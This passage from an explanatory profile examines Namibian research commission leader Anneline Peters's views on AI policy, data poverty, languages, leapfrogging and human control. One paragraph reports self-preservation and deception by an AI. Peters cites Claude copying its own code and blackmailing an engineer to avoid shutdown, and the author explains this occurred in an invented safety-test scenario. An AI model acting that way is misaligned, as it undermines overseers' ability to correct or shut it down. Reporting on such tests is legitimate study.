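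He was largely right about that. Most of the advice was already in the 2022 report, though the assessment added an international framework and newer figures. It repeated the advice because the government had not yet done most of what the task force had asked for. That failure supports Amugongo's complaint about reports that aren't acted on, but it doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

His comparison with OpenAI, which built ChatGPT without writing a readiness assessment, is weaker. A company can hire engineers and start building a product, but a government has to decide what its schools should teach and how to protect patients whose records a hospital puts into an AI system. It needs to know the state of the country to do either.

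Amugongo wanted the money to go to people instead. He proposed equipping 14 rural schools a year with electricity and computer labs, or 70 in five years. Unlike much of the official advice, this is concrete and easy to check, but at that rate it would take almost 50 years to reach as many schools as were offline in 2023. He did not say what the assessment cost, and since Japan's government supported it, cancelling it might have freed little Namibian money.

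A project in the port town of Lüderitz gives some idea of what school labs cost. allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a company called YYeni AI handed two AI tutoring labs to Angra Pequena Secondary School, the first of 120 government schools in the programme. The software tests pupils, has them work on what they got wrong, retests them, and shows teachers which topics to repeat. The energy company BW Kudu gave N$900,000 and the Namibian Ports Authority N$250,000. At that price, labs for 14 schools would cost about N$16 million a year, not counting power lines. Amugongo had asked for this sort of practical work, but the credit for it belongs to YYeni and its sponsors, not the commission.

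He also doubted the universities, arguing that Namibia contributed almost nothing to AI research and that a bachelor's degree in AI would mean little if the lecturers lacked practical expertise. Gaiseb's *NUST now offers AI courses* reports that NUST has since launched bachelor's and honours degrees in the subject. The Bank of Namibia paid for an AI and robotics centre that supports them. The degrees address the complaint that Namibia was not training people, but only the quality of the graduates and of the lecturers' published research can show whether the lecturers have the expertise he thought they might lack.

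The sharpest disagreement is over data protection. Amugongo argued that the assessment confused AI policy with older ICT policy. He pointed out that the United States leads the world in AI without a federal data protection law, and that Europe was reconsidering parts of its law to avoid stifling innovation. CIPIT considers Namibia's lack of a data protection law a serious gap because AI systems process personal data on a large scale, especially in health care.

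The two sides are partly talking about different goals. The United States has built a strong AI industry without such a law, but that does not show that its citizens are well protected. Namibia is also likely to use far more AI than it builds, so protection matters more to it. Even so, Amugongo had a point about what data protection leaves out. A tutoring program could keep every pupil's records safe and still mark correct answers wrong. Privacy rules would not catch that fault, but rules on testing and buying AI systems might. The assessment found that Namibia had no such rules for buying them.

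Amugongo did support one recommendation, the national AI institute, provided its leader had technical expertise and a record of AI research.

### The institute and the missing strategy

The commission opened the National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026, four years after the task force had recommended one. Its structure is based on four gaps that the readiness assessment had identified, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*. They are probably the four persistent problems that van der Walt lists from the assessment:

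- no formal rules for AI
- too little AI expertise
- gaps in infrastructure
- low public awareness

An institute can do much to improve expertise and awareness by training people, advising officials and explaining AI to the public. It can help draft rules, but Parliament or a ministry must adopt them. Infrastructure is the hardest of the four to improve, because broadband and data centres cost far more than a research institute usually has.

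The task force had not proposed a budget for the institute. If the commission pays for it from its own fund, Cabinet will have to approve the spending each year. If the commission also runs the institute, it may have a conflict of interest, since it awards grants to other research institutes that may compete with its own. Peters's field is HCI, so to meet Amugongo's condition the institute would need a director who has done research in AI itself.

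The institute opened before the government had a national AI strategy for it to carry out. The document launched in August 2025 was the readiness assessment, according to the revised text of CIPIT's article, though the article's web address still refers to Namibia's "recently launched" AI strategy. The assessment lays the foundation for a strategy by describing the country's condition and recommending action. A strategy would commit the government to particular goals and assign responsibility for meeting them. In early 2026 Peters and colleagues wrote that Namibia still lacked one, and there is no sign that Cabinet has adopted one since.

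Neighbouring countries were meanwhile quickly drafting AI policies, according to The Namibian's *Nipam to roll out AI training for civil servants*. A director at Nipam, the state's training institute for public administration, warned officials there that doing nothing was the easiest course.

The government has started to make some AI rules without waiting for the strategy, and it has given that work to bodies other than the commission. The ICT minister, Emma Theofelus, told an opposition lawmaker that her ministry was using African Union and southern African frameworks to guide how AI is governed (allAfrica, *Namibia*). In October 2026 Cabinet directed her ministry and the Prime Minister's office to write an internal policy on how civil servants may use AI (Shiimi, 2026, *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants*). The commission can contribute research and advice, but the ministries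 will write the rules that officials have to follow.

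## What does she say about AI in Namibia and Africa?

Peters gave her fullest public account of AI at the eighth National ICT Summit in Windhoek. NAMPA's *AI has the potential to revolutionise various sectors* (2024) dates her presentation to 9 September 2024 and reports her view that AI could speed up many of Namibia's development plans but would also bring difficulties. Republikein's *Africa's voice does not echo in AI* lists these as too little local data, too much dependence on imported AI, and shortages of money, infrastructure and cybersecurity. She also called for sound legislation and warned that AI might leave out African languages, values and indigenous knowledge. Four days after the presentation, The Brief's *Namibia’s AI progress hindered by skills shortage, infrastructure deficits, regulatory gaps* (2024) quoted similar remarks, probably from the same summit, though it didn't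 name the occasion.

The rest of the record consists mainly of news reports and interviews from 2023 to 2025, which quote a few of her sentences and paraphrase the others. The only substantial statement found from 2026 is the chapter she wrote with two colleagues at the commission.

### Data poverty

Peters uses "data poverty" to mean a shortage of data that developers can use to train AI. Sometimes the data exists but nobody can get at it because it is "lying in someone's drawer". In an August 2025 interview, reported in van der Walt's *Can AI replace human intelligence?*, Peters proposed that Namibia address this by training unemployed young people to clean and organise data, scraping everything it can find about the country, and putting the results in a repository for local developers.

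Digitising the paper records kept in drawers is the more promising half of this plan. If a ministry has decades of rainfall records on paper, people can type them up for use in a farming tool. Scraping is riskier in a country without a data protection law. The Namibian students in Peters's Facebook research posted openly for family and friends, but they did not agree to have their posts used to train a model. She has recognised a similar problem with indigenous knowledge. In AfricaLive's *The Path To Namibia’s Innovation-Led Future*, an undated interview apparently from 2024, she said that Namibia wanted repositories of such knowledge but had to share the benefits with communities to prevent exploitation. Scraping involves no negotiation with those communities, so a repository would need rules on consent and payment before anyone filled it.

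Peters told van der Walt that she can tell when an AI system omits the work of Namibian researchers because she knows them and their projects. This is a good way to notice omissions, but it doesn't show how common they are. Someone could measure that by asking several models about a fixed list of Namibian studies and counting how many each model describes correctly.

Her complaint about imported AI is harder to act on. Namibia is unlikely to train its own large general-purpose model because its population is small, and most richer countries import theirs too. Namibia can more realistically collect its own data, build applications on foreign models and test those models before a hospital or school relies on them.

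### Languages and culture

Peters had sounded more hopeful about languages at a youth event in Windhoek, probably in 2023. Lukas, reporting for the radio station Eagle FM, quotes her as saying that developers across Africa were building translation tools. At the 2024 summit she described the absence of African languages only as a possible consequence of AI.

The problem is worse for some languages than others. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online, while Khoekhoegowab, a Namibian language, has far less of both. A model could therefore score reasonably well on average across African languages and still be useless to many Namibians. A useful test for Namibia would be to ask a model the same questions in English, Oshiwambo and Khoekhoegowab, and have native speakers mark the answers.

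Language and culture are also separate problems. If a widow in northern Namibia asks who inherits her husband's cattle, a model may reply in perfect English but answer as if she lived in the United States. Peters told van der Walt that Namibian data might not fix this, because developers unknowingly build their own norms into their systems. She said this is why most models are centred on Europe and the United States. The data is probably at least as important, since a language model learns mostly from text its developers did not write. But developers choose that text and decide what counts as a good answer. If Peters is right about developers' influence, a repository would do little without Namibians who can build and adjust models, and she wants to train them as well.

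### Leapfrogging and foundations

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of technology that other countries went through. The standard example is the mobile phone, which reached many African households that had never had a landline. Peters told the summit that Namibia could leapfrog with AI, thanks to its young population and start-ups. According to The Brief, she also pointed to the country's extensive mobile networks and to high-performance computing centres at NUST and UNAM that were "currently underutilised".

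The comparison with phones is limited because a mobile phone can replace a landline, but AI can't replace the power lines and school internet connections it needs. The idle computing centres also suggest that a lack of hardware was not Namibia's main obstacle. More computers would not help much if few people had the skills or data to use the existing ones.

The leapfrogging argument seems to conflict with the 2026 chapter, in which Peters and colleagues defend a "foundation-first strategy" and call rural electricity coverage a fundamental challenge, but the two are compatible if leapfrogging means skipping particular stages but not the foundations. Peters evidently did not think Namibia could skip everything, since in September 2024 she also listed data centres, energy and telecommunications among the obstacles. But her emphasis changed. In 2024 she said of the mobile networks that "we have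 the infrastructure in place", whereas in the chapter she and her colleagues expect AI projects to follow once the government has finished its formal strategies, which a start-up acting on the leapfrogging argument would not wait for.

Peters most clearly wants to skip the stage of the four-year degree. She told AfricaLive that students' skills are obsolete by the time they graduate, because universities take years to approve new programmes. She would instead put unemployed young people through fast boot camps where they learn by working on real projects. The most able would become AI specialists, and virtual teams would sell their services abroad. She envisioned this for the national AI institute, which would combine a coding academy with work on online government services and research on AI governance. The Brief quoted her as saying, "AI doesn't require degrees but skills," and noted in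 the same article that 71 per cent of Namibians were under 35.

A boot camp could probably teach someone to build an appointment assistant for a clinic on top of an existing model. It is less likely to teach them to test whether the assistant gives worse answers in Oshiwambo, which takes some statistics and research experience. Short courses can also go out of date. Peters's example of a new AI job in 2023 was prompt engineering, which means wording instructions so that a model gives good results, and much of what a course in it taught would have concerned the quirks of that year's models. Exporting the skills is even harder now that AI models can do much of the routine programming that companies used to buy from beginners. The 2026 chapter presents NUST's new degrees, a more conventional approach, as a response to the shortage of experts.

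Peters had also become less confident about employment. In 2022 she dismissed fears that the new technologies would raise unemployment. Two years later she named job losses as one of the challenges facing Namibia, though she still expected training to create opportunities.

### Adamu's critique

Adamu (2022), in *No More Solutionism or Saviourism in Futuring African HCI*, questions the assumptions behind ideas like leapfrogging. The paper begins with Peters's closing keynote at the third AfriCHI, where she reflected on why its founders had wanted a place to examine conventional ideas about innovation. Adamu, a researcher at Lancaster University in England, asks how Africans might redefine innovation for themselves.

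Adamu argues that research on computing for development keeps describing Africa in terms of "lacks" and "gaps", starting with an African problem and ending with a Western technical solution. "Solutionism" is the belief that technology can fix social or political problems, and "saviourism" casts the outsider who brings the technology as a rescuer. Adamu objects that this way of thinking creates dependence and hides the abundance of local invention, much of which takes place outside universities and companies. The paper lists "leapfrogging", "appropriation" and "adaptation" as simplistic categories into which people sort African work. "Leapfrogging" does imply that there is a single path with richer countries ahead, so that even a country that skips a stage is still following them.

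Adamu does not direct this criticism at Peters, and the paper appeared two years before her summit speech. Much of that speech still fits the pattern, since she described Namibia by what it lacks, citing "data poverty" and "underdeveloped" home-grown solutions. She also told AfricaLive about a commission programme that fits the pattern, in which staff identify a community's challenges and train people to start businesses that address them. But in the same interview she called Namibians "extremely innovative" and blamed trade and payment barriers for keeping their products out of foreign markets. She also thought funders should count failed projects as a kind of success if people learned from them.

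Some gaps are real no matter who describes them. A school without electricity can't run a computer lab, and a minister who refused to discuss what schools lack would have trouble budgeting for it. Adamu's argument is stronger on the question of what to count. A readiness survey may count a country's AI companies and miss the mechanic who keeps a village's pumps running with improvised parts. But Adamu offers little help to an official who has to choose between projects, and describes the paper's main contribution as its questions.

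### Green hydrogen

On 5 September 2024, four days before the ICT summit presentation, Future Media News reported that Peters had spoken at the Global African Green Hydrogen Summit about using AI to make clean hydrogen easier to produce and adopt on a large scale. She told AfricaLive that AI could help mainly by reducing inefficiencies in the technology and managing the large amounts of data that big plants generate. For example, a plant that runs on wind and solar power has to keep adjusting to the weather, and a good forecast would help its operators decide when to make hydrogen and when to store power.

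Peters also expects hydrogen to help AI. Data centres need electricity and cooling water, which are both scarce in Namibia. She says the country imports up to 70 per cent of its electricity from South Africa. The hydrogen projects would build wind and solar parks and desalination plants along the coast, and could supply surplus power and fresh water to communities. The plan makes sense in principle, but it would make AI infrastructure depend on an industry that Namibia has yet to build. The plan also needs research money. In a 2023 article for the magazine FIRST, Peters described the country's research sector as weak and the commission as "heavily underfunded".

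### Law and privacy

At a UNESCO meeting on AI ethics, apparently in 2023, Peters gave one reason for legislation. New Era's *AI can improve SOEs performance* quotes her warning that AI can collect and analyse huge amounts of personal data, and that some countries have used facial recognition to track people. She wanted Namibia to monitor how people use AI.

The government has chosen a different order. The ICT minister, Emma Theofelus, said it would develop a national strategy before introducing legislation, according to ITWeb Africa's *Namibia taps Deloitte for AI*. Amugongo, the critic of the readiness assessment, also wanted ethical principles to come before laws. He argued in The Namibian's *Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report* that regulation should develop alongside real projects.

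That is reasonable for a general AI law, because a law written too early might regulate the wrong things, but it is a poor reason to delay data protection. Namibia already has a data protection bill, and a person whose face is in a police database needs the same protection whatever the AI strategy eventually recommends.

### Human control

"Human control must remain paramount," Peters said at the 2024 summit. In the 2025 interview she added that AI should remain a tool and that people must make the critical decisions. She did not say which decisions are critical or how much control is enough. For example, a bank clerk who approves 300 computer-generated loan decisions a day is formally in control but may not have time to question any of them.

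Peters told van der Walt a story that shows the difficulty. An AI system had invented a Namibian AI strategy, and people were so pleased with it that somebody put it into a politician's speech. Later, someone followed the links the system had cited and found that they led nowhere. People were involved at every stage, but for a while none of them checked it. Human control depends on people having the skill and time to make such checks. At the youth event in 2023, Peters had defined digital literacy as the ability to analyse information and tell what is real from what is fake.

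Her argument about instinct is weaker. Peters thinks AI will always lack instinct, and imagines an AI weapon that has the goal of killing and so makes no attempt to save children. The danger is real, but it comes from the weapon's goal and its possible failure to recognise a child. Human soldiers have instincts and have also killed children. She also said that making AI autonomous "will not work". That prediction now looks wrong, since AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, but her statement still makes sense as a warning about what people should delegate.

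Peters has also asked whether hallucinations and unexpected abilities could lead to "rogue" behaviour by AI systems, and called for guardrails "for AI itself" as well as for its creators. As evidence that AI can lie and sabotage, she cited Anthropic's model Claude. According to Van der Walt's article, Claude, deployed in business settings, copied its own code and reportedly blackmailed an engineer over an affair to avoid being shut down. The blackmail actually happened in a safety test for which Anthropic had invented the company, the engineer and the affair, though the test is still evidence of how a model may behave. In these statements, Peters does not say whether she thinks people could lose control of advanced AI altogether or whether it could cause a catastrophe.

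### Who takes part in decisions

The 2026 chapter draws on the UNESCO principles that Peters discussed in Bangkok in 2025, and goes further on inclusion. It commits Namibia to "human-centred" AI, with women, young people and rural communities involved in all AI decisions and initiatives. The chapter has three authors, so the commitment is the commission's position and may not be in her own words. But it resembles her comment to AfricaLive that research needs government, universities, companies and communities, and that something will go wrong if any of them is missing.

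A ministry can't consult villagers each time it renews a software licence, so this principle would be more useful if it specified which decisions require consultation and when. Nurses and patients at a clinic in the Kavango region, for example, could change much more about a diagnostic tool before the ministry buys it than afterwards. The chapter also does not explain how the commission would choose participants or what would happen if they objected. In September 2024 Peters said the national AI working group, which is drafting the strategy, was made up of ministries, government agencies and universities. She did not mention any seats for young people or rural communities.
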